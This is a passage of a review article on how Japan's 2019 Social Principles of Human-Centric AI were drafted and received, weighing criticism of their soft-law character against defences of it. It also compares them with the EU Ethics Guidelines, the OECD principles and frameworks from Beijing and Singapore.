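# Reception and criticism of Japan's 2019 Social Principles of Human-Centric AI

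## What do the 2019 principles say, and whom do they address?

The Social Principles of Human-Centric AI are a statement of Japanese government policy on artificial intelligence. The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a group of cabinet ministers chaired by the Chief Cabinet Secretary, adopted them on 29 March 2019. They set out three values, a description of the society in which AI should operate, and seven principles. They impose no legal duties or penalties, and the OECD's *Social Principles of Human-centric AI* (2025), an entry in its database of national AI policies, lists them as active and non-binding. Commentators have asked whether a non-binding text changes anything, and whether the wording is too broad to guide anyone.

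Lawyers call guidance of this kind soft law, which states how people should act but, unlike hard law, cannot be enforced by courts or authorities. In December 2018 the Tokyo law firm Nishimura & Asahi explained the preference for soft law as a way to reach international agreement among many different parties, through shared best practices and non-binding guidelines. The preference lasted, and *Norms in New Technological Domains*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the confirmation of Japan's "soft-law approach" to January 2022, when the economy ministry issued voluntary governance guidelines for companies.

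The Social Principles are also part of a larger programme, Society 5.0, which the government introduced in 2016 as its vision of a human-centred society built on AI, robotics and connected devices. In CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, the policy scholar Hiroki Habuka treats the introduction of Society 5.0 as a milestone in the promotion of AI. Promoting AI is a large part of the Social Principles too, and their opening section presents it as a key technology against labour shortages, an ageing population and rural depopulation. The timing had to do with diplomacy. 上河辺 (2023) recounts in *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* that Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and proposed the principles there that year.

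### The council and its members

A panel of experts under the Cabinet Office wrote the principles. It first met on 8 May 2018, according to the minutes of that meeting (Cabinet Office, *第1回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録*, 2018), and held eight meetings that year. Osamu Sudoh, a professor of information studies at the University of Tokyo, chaired the panel. The vice-chair, Hiroaki Kitano, ran Sony Computer Science Laboratories and led an AI task force at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

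The Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, the official English text, lists 25 members. Eleven held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and Yahoo Japan. The others came mostly from universities and public research institutes, but also included a law firm partner, a doctor from the Japan Medical Association and the head of a study group on technology for elderly people. One member, Hiroshi Yamakawa, also led an initiative to develop AI with broad, human-like abilities.

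In February 2019 the government moved the panel under the ministers' council. At the last meeting before adoption, on 28 February, a secretariat official said the move was meant to make the text the unified view of the government. The minutes of that meeting, the Cabinet Office's *人間中心のＡＩ社会原則会議議事録* (2019), also cover a month of public consultation, which drew 115 comments, 92 of them from ten organisations. Intel, Salesforce, Fujitsu and IBM's Japanese arm were among the companies that commented, and the adopted text includes some of their points. For example, the remark that the five parts of the AI-Ready Society are "equally important" came from Intel.

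Members shared the draft abroad while they were still writing it. Sudoh and another member, Susumu Hirano, sat on the expert group that prepared the OECD's AI principles. By the council's own account, recorded in a Cabinet Office summary of a December 2020 meeting, the OECD principles, and then the G20's, largely reflected the Japanese ones.

### What the text contains

The document begins with its three values. Under *dignity*, the council rejects a society in which people depend too heavily on AI, or in which others use AI to control people's behaviour for the sake of efficiency. *Diversity and inclusion* means that people of different backgrounds can each pursue their own well-being. *Sustainability* covers social disparities, climate change and new businesses.

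The document then describes the AI-Ready Society, the council's term for a society that has changed enough to gain the full benefits of AI. The changes concern people's abilities, industry, the conditions for innovation, governance, and social systems such as health care and transport. The term came from the secretariat, and one member said in December 2018 that she found it very hard to understand. The adopted text has a long footnote on the term.

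The seven principles make up the core. Each has an introductory passage and several bullet points, and the demands differ a good deal in kind:

| Principle | One demand it contains |
|---|---|
| Human-centric | The use of AI must not infringe the human rights that the Constitution and international standards guarantee. |
| Education and literacy | Anyone should be able to learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science, and adults should have chances to retrain. |
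| Privacy protection | AI that uses personal data should let individuals take a substantial part in managing the privacy of those data. |
| Ensuring security | Society must not depend on a single type of AI, or on a few. |
| Fair competition | A dominant country or company must not use its position to collect data unfairly. |
| Fairness, accountability and transparency | People should get an appropriate explanation of when AI is in use, how it obtains and uses data, and what ensures that its results are appropriate. |
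| Innovation | The government must reform regulations that hold AI back. |

The principles cover a very wide range of systems because the council declined to define AI strictly. It cited definitions from the European Commission's expert group and the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, found both open to interpretation, and treated AI as "highly complex information systems in general". The main reasons, which Kitano gave in December 2018, were that no clear definition exists and that AI usually works as one component of a larger system, so a narrow definition would invite unproductive disputes over whether a given product counts. Another council member, Hiroshi Maruyama of the company Preferred Networks, had objected to an earlier wording about systems that learn from data, since a Go program can also improve by playing against itself.

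Several public comments called the wording too broad. Hiroshi Nakagawa, a member from the research institute RIKEN, conceded that it covered everything. Kitano answered that almost every advanced system would soon contain AI anyway, so the two descriptions would mean much the same thing. The council kept the broad wording and explained why in the introduction.

### Legislators first, developers second

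Two features of the document matter for the criticism and are easy to miss.

In section 4, the council directs the seven principles to "society (especially state legislative and administrative bodies)". Under a separate heading, "AI R&D and Utilization Principles", it asks developers and business operators to write and comply with their own principles, based on the three values and the seven principles. That section is two short paragraphs long and lists no principles itself. The economy ministry reads the document the same way in its governance guidelines (METI, 2022), with social principles for society as a whole and, under them, principles that companies set for themselves.

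The council deliberately left the heading empty. The draft of December 2018 still contained about six sample principles for developers, but the adopted text has none. In the minutes of that December's meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第８回 人間中心のＡＩ社会原則検討会議議事録* (2018), Kitano observes that the seven principles already cover nearly everything in the samples, and suggests that developers write their own within the framework.

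The seven principles are therefore not meant mainly for engineers, who may find little in them to act on. Even so, managers of AI businesses "must have an accurate understanding of AI", and the demands on personal data and explanations would fall on whoever builds or runs a system. Legislators get few instructions. Only one sentence in the seven principles has "the government" as its subject, and it is about removing regulatory obstacles.

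The phrase "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" occurs once, in the paragraphs on developers' principles, where the council calls for a quick international consensus and for countries to share the results in such a framework. The phrase describes an exchange between countries about what developers should do, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the council's description of the seven principles.

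The conclusion holds despite the misquotation. In December 2018 the Japan Medical Association's member asked whether the text resembled a constitution, a law or a guideline, and whether anyone could punish a breach. Sudoh replied that it was basically a philosophy, without the binding force of a constitution, and that he hoped others would write guidelines to reflect it. The council did not rule out binding law, however, and in the passage on governance it calls for flexible measures through both legislation and technical steps by industry.

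### The communications ministry's separate principles

Japan had more than one set of government AI principles, and a critic who writes of "Japan's AI principles" may mean any of them. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) ran its own expert conference from October 2016 and published draft guidelines for AI research and development in July 2017. It drafted the principles for its guidelines on AI use in 2018 and published those guidelines in August 2019. These two sets of guidelines, the MIC principles, are for people who build AI and people who put it to use.

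MIC's two guidelines address what the Social Principles leave open. MIC describes both as a reference for developers and service providers writing their own principles under the Social Principles. A chart in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, by economy ministry official 飯野 (2024), places all three documents on one timeline, each under the body that issued it. The timeline leads to the joint AI guidelines for business that the two ministries published in April 2024.

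Some of the scholarship examines other Japanese AI principles, so its findings may not apply to the Social Principles. Kozuka, in *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, analyses the 2017 draft, which set out nine research and development principles for developers, as "state-induced self-regulation". *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質* (2023), a Japanese article in the *Keio SFC Journal*, mainly compares the MIC principles with those of other countries. It finds that items that look identical, such as those on sustainability or emergency preparedness, can differ in content between Japan and elsewhere. Establishing whether the same holds for the Social Principles would require a separate comparison.

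### The draft in the press and in the minutes

The public first heard of the Social Principles on 27 November 2018, when the business daily Nikkei put the draft at the top of its front page. Nikkei described the draft as "legal guidelines" that would make companies responsible for explaining the decisions of their AI software. It also reported that the government would base legislation on the rules and urge G20 members to adopt them in Osaka the following June. S&T Office Tokyo's *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions* reproduces Nikkei's report in English.

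Sudoh opened the 13 December meeting by correcting this. He was pleased with the attention but had received many worried enquiries, and he told members that neither the government nor the chairs had any such plan. The text was to be non-binding, like the OECD's. He preferred the headline that another daily, the Mainichi, had run on 8 December, because it put the use of AI ahead of regulation.

That exchange is part of the material that M. Maruyama (not the council member) studied in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision* (2023). Maruyama ran a quantitative text analysis on the minutes of the eight meetings of 2018 and used the topics of each session to trace how the principles developed. There are no individual findings in the abstract. The material ends before the public consultation and the final meeting.

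The minutes show how the worry about obligations affected the wording. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a partner at Nishimura & Asahi, said he had learned from the Nikkei story that readers mistake a statement of ideals for a list of company duties, and he urged particular care with privacy and accountability. The draft called for an appropriate explanation of how AI systems operate. Takehiro Ohya, a law professor, proposed asking instead how the operator ensures appropriate results. Nakagawa agreed, because he doubted that anyone could explain the inner workings intelligibly and thought the demand would constrain developers. The adopted text follows Ohya's proposal.

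The adopted text also dropped the draft's demand that the data AI uses be as complete and fair as possible. Shinichi Urakawa, an insurance executive, had objected that ordinary companies would hardly be able to build AI under this rule, since real data always have gaps. Yutaka Kidawara, whose institute worked on speech recognition, feared that a fairness rule would oblige it to handle every dialect, and he asked for fairness within a system's design philosophy. His concern helps explain why the first bullet point of the adopted principle begins "Under AI's design concept, all people are treated fairly".

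In February 2019 the council also removed a clause on human intervention from the human-centric principle. The secretariat had added it after an electronics industry association suggested leaving room for people to step in where automation goes too far, an idea also in the EU expert group's draft. Kitano objected that where an AI system of assured quality performs better than people, a general rule in favour of intervention would mean accepting worse results and, ultimately, deaths. Koichi Hori, an engineering professor, cited research on aircraft collision avoidance in which the AI usually does better than the human. The members restored the earlier wording, under which people must "judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI.

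## Are the principles too vague and too weak to change behaviour?

People who call Japan's AI principles weak tend to make three complaints at once: the text has no legal force, its wording is too open to test, and no body checks whether anyone follows it. A text can have one of these problems without the others. A voluntary standard, for example, can be worded precisely enough to test.

*AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向* (2020), by Tagui Ichikawa, an innovation researcher at Hitotsubashi University, covers principles from ten bodies, including the Japanese council and MIC. Ichikawa called such principles a very weak form of governance and mere lists of more or less obvious items, such as human rights, fairness and transparency. A developer might still use one as a checklist, but a government deciding how to regulate AI would get little from it, because the lists do not explain which feature of AI makes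 each item necessary or what kind of rule should follow. Ichikawa's criticism is of AI principles in general and does not single out the Social Principles.

The Social Principles have no legal force. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI policies of seven countries and the EU, and classifies the document as "nonbinding principles with no direct penalty mechanism". It wrongly credits the document to the economy ministry, METI. The framework scores legal force separately from detail, because voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than a law does. It covers only what policies provide on paper, so the classification doesn't show whether the principles have changed anyone's behaviour.

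### What would count as a breach?

The council asked for "appropriate explanations", with their content to be settled "on a case-by-case basis" according to how and where an organisation uses AI. It did not specify who must explain, to whom, or who decides what a given case requires. If a bank's AI system turned down a loan and the bank told the applicant only that the application had failed, the bank would have covered none of the topics that the principle lists for an explanation, such as when AI is in use. But the bank could reply that a general notice on its website was appropriate, and nothing in the text would prove it wrong.

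Other passages of the Cabinet Office text have the same problem. It makes "appropriate stakeholders" responsible for the consequences of AI "depending on the nature of the problem", so an injured person cannot tell from it whom to approach. It also says that a mechanism to ensure trust in AI "must be established", but the council did not specify who should build it or by when.

Some of the wording is firmer. The fairness principle rejects unjustified discrimination and lists grounds such as race, gender, nationality, age and religion, so a recruiter whose system filtered out foreigners for no good reason would plainly breach it. The human rights clause is usable because it refers to the Constitution and international standards, for which courts and treaty bodies have already worked out tests, though it adds little to existing law. One could also count the retraining places open to working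 adults and the elderly, but the council set no target. The vagueness is worst on explanation and responsibility, where a person harmed by an AI system would most need something definite. These examples come from reading the English text, not from published criticism.

There is better evidence that the wording causes trouble in practice. *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), by an expert group at the economy ministry (METI), reports that members of an AI industry group tried to turn AI principles into in-house rules and concluded that they needed practical guidelines in between. Its diagram puts the Social Principles at the top, each company's own measures at the bottom and a "governance gap" between them that many companies find difficult. The experts also recorded the view that adopting an AI policy does not by itself bring a company's behaviour into line with the principles.

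The same experts defended open wording, arguing that the state should set goals and let companies find the means, because detailed rules fall behind the technology and can hold it back. Some of the companies they heard from feared that any official checklist would become a de facto obligation. The council also addressed the seven principles mainly to legislators and administrators, who need a direction more than a test. I think this is a fair defence of the document as a first step, but only if somebody writes the detail afterwards.

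The council also did not give anyone the job of checking whether the principles were followed. Its mandate was to examine the principles and propose them to ministers. In the conclusion, it asks that government policies reflect the principles and that future revisions follow changes in technology and society, but it sets no review date. It also creates no duty to report, so a ministry could ignore all seven principles without having to explain itself under this document.

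### Shimpo's warning from privacy policies

Fumio Shimpo, a law professor at Keio University, made the most developed argument that principles of this kind lose their effect. His 2020 article, *AI原則は機能するか？* ("Do AI principles work?"), is mostly about the MIC principles, the EU Guidelines and the OECD's recommendation, and mentions the Social Principles only in a table of initiatives. His argument is still relevant to them because he worried about companies writing their own principles, which the council asked them to do.

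Shimpo had surveyed 97 sets of principles and guidelines from Japan and abroad. Public bodies had sharply increased their output in 2018, and he called 2019 the first year of company AI principles. He forecast a boom in 2020, when companies would publish principles to avoid being left behind, many would copy them, and researchers would draw up tables of ticks and crosses to show which items each set contained. He saw no value in publishing a principle unless the company had worked out why it needed it and what it would do about it.

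Shimpo's precedent was the Japanese privacy policy. In 2004 the cabinet adopted a basic policy on personal information that encouraged businesses to publish their approach to it. Many did, but a good number copied another company's policy. By the time Shimpo wrote, copies that still contained the original company's name had disappeared, but many policies were still word for word the same. An expert panel of Japan's Consumer Commission had already concluded in 2011 that privacy policies had largely become a formality.

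Shimpo traced this to the law. Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information required businesses to disclose certain facts about the data they held, but not to publish a privacy policy. A company that published a policy and didn't follow it broke no law if it had made the required disclosures properly, so nobody had reason to examine what the policy promised. The government was preparing an amendment to require more disclosures, but Shimpo noted that it would not make it illegal for a company to depart from its policy.

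In the United States, a company can break the law by failing to keep a promise it chose to make. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the commission can treat a company as deceptive if it promises in its privacy policy to protect data and then does not. The commission can order the company to stop, after a formal hearing, and can seek an injunction. Shimpo put the penalty for defying an order at up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

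From this he drew two proposals for AI:

- **Statutory disclosure.** Companies would publish their AI principles because a law required it, as Japanese law already requires sellers of financial products to publish their solicitation policies. Shimpo had told the Personal Information Protection Commission in May 2019 that a mismatch between a privacy policy and actual practice should be open to enforcement, and he suggested moving AI principles in the same direction.
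- **A basic law.** In Japan a basic law sets out the aims and direction of policy in a field. Shimpo's would promote emerging technologies and turn the non-binding principles into statutory ones.

He was careful to present the basic law as a way to promote technology. When he published eight principles for robots in 2015, opponents had objected that tighter regulation would discourage development. He cited the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines as an example of soft law leading to hard law. The guidelines were not binding, and many member countries had no privacy law at the time. By 2020 every member had one, and countries outside the OECD had also built the guidelines' eight principles into their laws.

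The privacy precedent is hard to dismiss because it comes from the same country and involved the same kind of official encouragement. The American remedy is less convincing because it works only when a company's promise is specific enough to be broken. It would be hard to show that a company promising "appropriate explanations" had deceived anyone, and the threat of enforcement might push companies to make even vaguer promises. Parliament could avoid this by listing what companies must disclose about their AI systems, but Shimpo did not draft such a list.

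### The case for soft law

The main defence comes from Kyoko Yoshinaga, also of Keio University. *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (Yoshinaga, 2025) defends Japan's soft-law system as a whole, and above all the business guidelines that followed the Social Principles.

She argues that the label "voluntary" misleads foreign readers. Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines because ignoring them can damage a company's reputation or lose it the government's support, and can lead to stricter regulation later. Foreign companies may also face tighter oversight. Leading firms often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. She also says companies fear losing public trust far more than a legal penalty.

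Yoshinaga adds that Japan does not rely on soft law alone but also amends the laws for particular sectors. Only some of the amendments she cites impose restrictions. The law on digital platforms requires fairness from platform providers, and the financial instruments law makes high-speed algorithmic traders register and manage their risks. But the changes to copyright and personal information law made it easier to train AI models, and the change to the road traffic law allowed highly automated driving under certain conditions.

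Shimpo's precedent is also a problem for Yoshinaga's argument. Companies published many policies at the government's request but did little to carry them out. The social pressure Yoshinaga describes depends on what the public can see, and outsiders can see whether a company has published AI principles much more easily than whether its engineers apply them. AI failures may attract more attention than poor data handling did, which would help her argument, but she does not make the comparison.

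Ichikawa partly agreed with her in the 2025 paper for CSIS, arguing that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of how government and industry deal with each other. In Ichikawa's view, though, soft law reduces only unintentional risks, because malicious actors will not comply with it. It also works mainly at large companies, since guidelines often do not reach small and medium-sized ones. Yoshinaga's mechanism may explain why small firms are harder to influence. A company with a seat on a government commission knows the guidelines and has a relationship with the ministry to protect, while most small firms have neither that knowledge nor such a relationship.

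Both sides offer very few figures that would help settle this. Shimpo counted about ten Japanese companies with published AI principles in January 2020, ten months after the council's text. Those companies had drawn on the MIC principles and added work of their own, so the number cannot be credited to the Social Principles, and it measures publication rather than conduct. Yoshinaga writes that many technology companies were following the earlier guidelines before the ministries merged them in 2024, but cites no number or survey. Ichikawa's statement about small firms also lacks a figure. The case for soft law in Japan therefore gives plausible reasons why companies would comply, but its results remain unproven. Yoshinaga concedes that the model rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail.

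### From principles to guidelines to a statute

The government first responded with more guidance. METI's experts judged binding rules for AI across all sectors "unnecessary at the moment" and proposed voluntary guidelines for companies, which the ministry issued in 2021 and revised in January 2022. Under the experts' outline, companies would set up a risk management process, a way to escalate problems to senior staff, internal audits and a role for outside evaluation. This partly answers the complaint that the principles are vague, because anyone with access to a company can check whether it carries out internal audits.

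The experts wrote in their report that it would be desirable for the government to evaluate objectively whether companies satisfy the guidelines. But later, among the issues they left for the future, they suggested that it might be better to track the use of the guidelines only "loosely", for example through a survey. They also acknowledged that companies might have too little incentive to use the guidelines at all, and suggested the possibility of extra points in public tenders for companies that respect AI principles.

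In April 2024 the two ministries merged METI's guidelines with MIC's two sets to make the AI Guidelines for Business, which build on the Social Principles. They have revised the guidelines several times, most recently in March 2026. The guidelines are for developers, providers and business users of AI, so a company can find its own role in them more easily than in the seven principles. They remain voluntary, but in May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, issued a guideline that applies their common principles when ministries buy and contract for generative AI. This gives suppliers that want government business a commercial reason to take the AI Guidelines for Business seriously, though companies that do not sell to the state have no such reason.

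Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Act set up a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and requires a national basic plan. Ministries can ask companies for information, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and issue guidance or advice, but the Act imposes no fines or criminal penalties on companies. A stricter outline from a ruling-party team in February 2024 would have required developers of advanced systems to notify and report to the government. The Act also provides for official guidelines in line with international norms, and the government issued a set in December 2025.

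| Instrument | Legal force | Can a company test itself against it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Principles (2019) | None | In a few places | Nobody |
| METI governance guidelines (2021–22) | None | Yes, on internal procedures | Companies themselves, with surveys suggested |
| AI Guidelines for Business (2024, revised to 2026) | None, but they count in government purchasing | Better, because they address separate roles | Companies themselves, and ministries as buyers |
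| AI Promotion Act (2025) | A statute without penalties for companies | Hardly, and it leaves the detail to guidelines | Ministries, in cases of misuse |

The Act's most useful tool may be publicity. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, the government can publicly disclose noncompliance where misuse has harmed people's rights. This could change behaviour if Yoshinaga is right that Japanese companies fear damage to their reputation more than a fine. But disclosure comes only after harm, so a company that publishes principles and ignores them faces no consequences under the Act until someone is hurt.

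The Act is quite close in form to what Shimpo wanted. CSIS describes it as a "basic law", and like his proposal it is framed as a measure to promote technology. But Shimpo wanted a basic law to give the existing principles statutory status. The provisions that Prabhakar and colleagues list cover planning, research, adoption, safety and international cooperation, and do not mention the seven principles of 2019. Japan has adopted the part of his programme that companies were least likely to oppose and left out his other proposal, a duty to publish principles with consequences for breaking them.

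Ministries need knowledgeable staff to use even these modest powers. Ichikawa warns that only MIC and METI have officials with real knowledge of AI, and only a few, because Japanese civil servants normally stay for life and ministries recruit few specialists from outside. The Cabinet Office, which is central to government-wide strategy, borrows most of its staff from those two ministries for short periods.

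## How do they compare with the EU Guidelines and other principles of the time?

Scholars have compared the Social Principles with the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the EU Guidelines), published on 8 April 2019, ten days after Japanese ministers adopted the Japanese text. The EU Guidelines are not binding. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, wrote them. The European Commission had set up the group in June 2018, but it worked independently.

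The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) states that trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements for it. People must keep oversight of AI systems and be able to make their own informed decisions. The systems must be safe and reliable, protect privacy and handle data properly, be open about how they work, treat people fairly whatever their background, and benefit society and the environment. Somebody must also answer for the results. An assessment list turns these requirements into questions that an organisation can ask about its own AI system. Anyone could try the list between 26 June and 1 December 2019, and over 350 organisations did so and sent comments, according to Larsson's *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* (2020). A revised list came out in July 2020.

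### Whom each text is for

Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, describes the EU Guidelines as ethical guidance for AI practitioners. The Japanese council wrote mainly for legislators and administrators, and most of the other differences follow from this.

| | Social Principles | EU Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Legislators and administrators | People who develop or deploy AI |
| Legal basis | The Constitution and international human rights standards | EU fundamental rights, with compliance with existing law as a condition |
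| Detail | Seven principles with a few bullet points each | Seven requirements, methods for meeting them and an assessment list |
| Checking | None | Self-assessment |
| Prominent in one text only | Education, fair competition, innovation | Human oversight, data quality, redress |

The table understates Europe's interest in public policy. The expert group had two documents to write, and the second, a set of policy and investment recommendations published in June 2019, is the closer match for a Japanese text about what the state should do. The group asked for a survey of EU law to check whether existing rules still served their purpose, and noted that new legal measures might be necessary. The Japanese council put more weight on removing rules than on adding them.

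The fair competition principle has no equivalent among the seven European requirements. The Cabinet Office text uses it to oppose "infringement of sovereignty" by a country that dominates AI, and says that AI should not unfairly concentrate wealth and social influence. The council proposed no way to prevent either.

The two texts treat human oversight differently, although MIC's table of nine sets of AI principles from Japan and abroad lists their provisions together under human intervention and control. The European requirement is about supervising a system in operation, while the council's sentence is that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use AI. The council had removed a clause on human intervention a month before adoption. MIC's 2017 draft is closer to the European position. In its comments on controllability, as Kozuka notes, developers should consider human supervision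 and measures such as shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network.

### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a company ranks job applicants with an AI system trained on records of its past hires. Few of those hires had long career gaps, so the system gives applicants with such gaps lower scores. A woman who spent five years at home with her children gets a low score and is rejected.

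Under the EU Guidelines, the company would work through the assessment list. It would check the quality of its training data, look for unfair bias, keep records that make its decisions traceable, and have a person oversee the rankings. It would also tell applicants that it uses AI and explain decisions in a way that suits them. The expert group asked for special attention to situations where one side has more power or information, such as between employers and employees. The applicant could cite the requirements on bias and explanation, and the demand for accessible redress.

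She could not enforce any of these, but she could enforce the EU's data protection regulation, which Gascon Marcen (2020) discusses alongside the EU Guidelines in *Los principios para el desarrollo de la Inteligencia Artificial en Japón*. The regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. They can also ask whether such a decision was made and obtain meaningful information about its logic. If a recruiter looked at the rankings and made the final choice, the company could argue that the decision was not solely automated.

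Under the Social Principles, the company would first write its own AI principles and then comply with them. The applicant could cite the ban on unjustified discrimination, but a career gap is not among the grounds the council listed, so she would have to argue that the gap is a proxy for gender. She could ask for an "appropriate explanation" and, under the privacy principle, for a substantial say in how the company handles her personal data. But the text contains nothing about appeal or redress.

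The council knew about the kind of bias that cost her the job. The section on the AI-Ready Society distinguishes statistical bias, bias caused by social conditions and bias from malicious intent. But it lists these among things that people in general should understand, and the council had dropped the draft's demand for data as complete and fair as possible. MIC's table has no entry for the Social Principles in its row on data quality. A company that answered the questions in the European assessment list honestly could find the fault before anyone lost a job over it. A Japanese legislator could take the fairness principle as a reason to regulate recruitment software, but would find little advice on what the rule should be.

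### What scholars found when they compared them

Gascon Marcen, a legal scholar at the University of Zaragoza, considers the Japanese and European texts very similar. Both call for human-centred AI that contributes to social well-being, and both include safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and accountability. She explains the similarity by a shared respect for democracy, the rule of law and human rights, which she contrasts with mass surveillance in China. She describes the council's seven principles correctly but wrongly attributes them to MIC's expert conference.

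Gascon Marcen also describes the G20's Osaka summit in June 2019, where leaders committed themselves to a human-centred approach and welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles. The G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, and she wonders whether the declaration will have any practical effect. Governments with such different practices can accept the same headings, which suggests that the headings are little guide to how Japan and the EU would treat the rejected applicant.

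Gascon Marcen notes the similarity and concludes that it is time to move beyond principles, with legally binding duties where necessary, training for developers and suitable research funding. She also suggests that Japan and the EU consider red lines for activities that nobody should entrust to AI. She advises Japan to follow the Commission's plans for legislation, and thinks the EU could learn from Japan's copyright exception for text and data mining.

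Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, has made two comparisons, each of a different Japanese text. His 2019 article covers the Social Principles. According to Larsson, Kozuka found that both sides want human-centred AI and are committed to democracy and constitutional rights, but that the Social Principles are more policy-oriented, while the EU Guidelines start from rights. This fits the job-screening case, where the applicant finds more to rely on in the European text because it starts with the rights of people like her rather than with the kind of society the council wanted to build.

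The second comparison is in a later blog post, ECGI's *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI*, which Kozuka wrote when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. Kozuka uses "Japanese AI Principles" to mean MIC's two sets of principles, and again finds that the EU and Japan agreed on human-centred AI but then diverged. The EU decided it needed a binding law to supplement voluntary commitments, while Japan focused on helping industry apply the principles through governance guidelines and shared examples of good practice. Japan has since passed the AI Promotion Act, but the act has no penalties for companies, so the contrast still largely holds.

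The finding about policy and rights does not extend to the MIC principles. MIC wrote for developers and users, as the European group did, and a reader who compared only those texts could easily conclude that Japan and the EU had the same aim.

### Differences under the same headings

The most detailed comparison of wording is also about the MIC principles. In a 2023 *Keio SFC Journal* article, Hatakeyama and Oiso compared MIC's two sets of principles with a review of 116 documents done for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The review had sorted the documents' contents into eleven topics, such as transparency, privacy and dignity. Hatakeyama and Oiso collected each topic's terms, translated them into Japanese, searched the MIC texts for them and for passages with the same meaning, and compared the content on each side.

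MIC's texts cover ten of the eleven topics. The missing one is solidarity, which the authors regard as particular to the EU. Under the shared headings, they found several differences:

- On fairness, many documents call for a right to appeal or object. MIC leaves this out and expects consumers to look after themselves by seeking information and understanding it.
- On harm, the international documents discuss cyberwar, hacking and military use. MIC concentrates on technical safety and proper use, and does not deal with disasters or pandemics.
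- On sustainability, MIC presents AI only as a help in solving social problems, which Hatakeyama and Oiso call abstract optimism. Other documents acknowledge that AI can work against sustainability, for example through its demand for energy.

The Social Principles have the same gap on appeals, as the applicant discovered, and the same gap on energy. The council described AI as a means of dealing with climate change but did not mention the electricity that AI itself uses, whereas the European group wanted AI systems to be environmentally friendly. The criticism about deliberate harm fits less well. In its security principle, the council acknowledges that AI cannot always respond properly to rare events or deliberate attacks, and calls for research to reduce the risks.

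### Criticism of the EU Guidelines

The EU text is more useful to the applicant, but European critics found many faults with it. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, called the process "ethics washing". The group had drafted prohibitions on certain uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, and he objected that industry representatives and their allies had softened them. Klöver and Fanta, two other critics whom Gascon Marcen cites, said representatives of Nokia, IBM and SAP got the fixed limits removed. Yochai Benkler of Harvard Law School feared more generally that industry had too much control over the rules for AI.

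Business also had a large part in the Japanese council. The European group at least included consumer organisations and the digital rights group Access Now, while the council had no members from consumer or digital rights organisations. The prohibitions were still dropped from the European text, and neither final text contains the firm red lines that Gascon Marcen later proposed.

Davola and colleagues, also cited by Gascon Marcen, argued that the assessment list doesn't help in deciding whether to build a system or how to handle ambiguous cases. They thought its requirements were too vague and had too little consequence to create trust. In the job-screening case, a company could answer every question about its ranking system without asking whether a machine should rank people at all. The Social Principles are no better on this point. The council insisted that people must set the objectives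 and ask "What are we using AI for?", but it left that question to society as a whole.

Sources differ on which EU document Michael Veale, a researcher in technology and law, was criticizing. Gascon Marcen cites him as saying that the EU Guidelines were a long series of recommendations without clear priorities and largely ignored infrastructure and power. According to Larsson, he was criticizing the later policy and investment recommendations. Larsson's account makes Veale's complaint about power more relevant to Japan, because those recommendations are the closer European counterpart to the Social Principles. The Japanese council did slightly better than the Europeans on power, since it at least identified the problem of dominant companies and countries in its fair competition principle.

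Apart from their wording, the EU Guidelines had the advantage of influencing policy. Larsson finds that they clearly influenced the European Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which proposed separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and acknowledged that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Guidelines' requirements thus helped to show where legislation was missing.

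### The OECD, Beijing and Singapore

The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI on 22 May 2019. One part sets out five principles for those who develop and run AI, and another makes five points for governments, including one on skills and the labour market. The Japanese council had treated these two audiences very unequally. It had claimed that the OECD text largely reflected Japan's, but if so, the OECD also added demands on developers and operators that the council had left out, such as making data and decisions traceable.

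Also in May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles, with support from leading Chinese universities and from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Larsson summarizes the principles' central aim as AI that benefits humankind and nature. This aim is about as broad as anything in the Japanese text, though the Beijing principles also address long-term risk.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, also first issued in 2019, is much closer to a company's daily decisions. Kozuka describes its three options for human involvement: a person makes the final decision, the AI decides alone, or a person supervises and can step in when something unexpected happens. The company chooses based on how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be and how likely the AI is to make one. A recruiter would have to consider how much an unfair rejection would harm an applicant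 and how often the AI ranks applicants wrongly. This approach would also have answered Kitano's objection to the intervention clause in Tokyo, because a company with a very reliable system could justify leaving decisions to it.

### Counting and scoring principles

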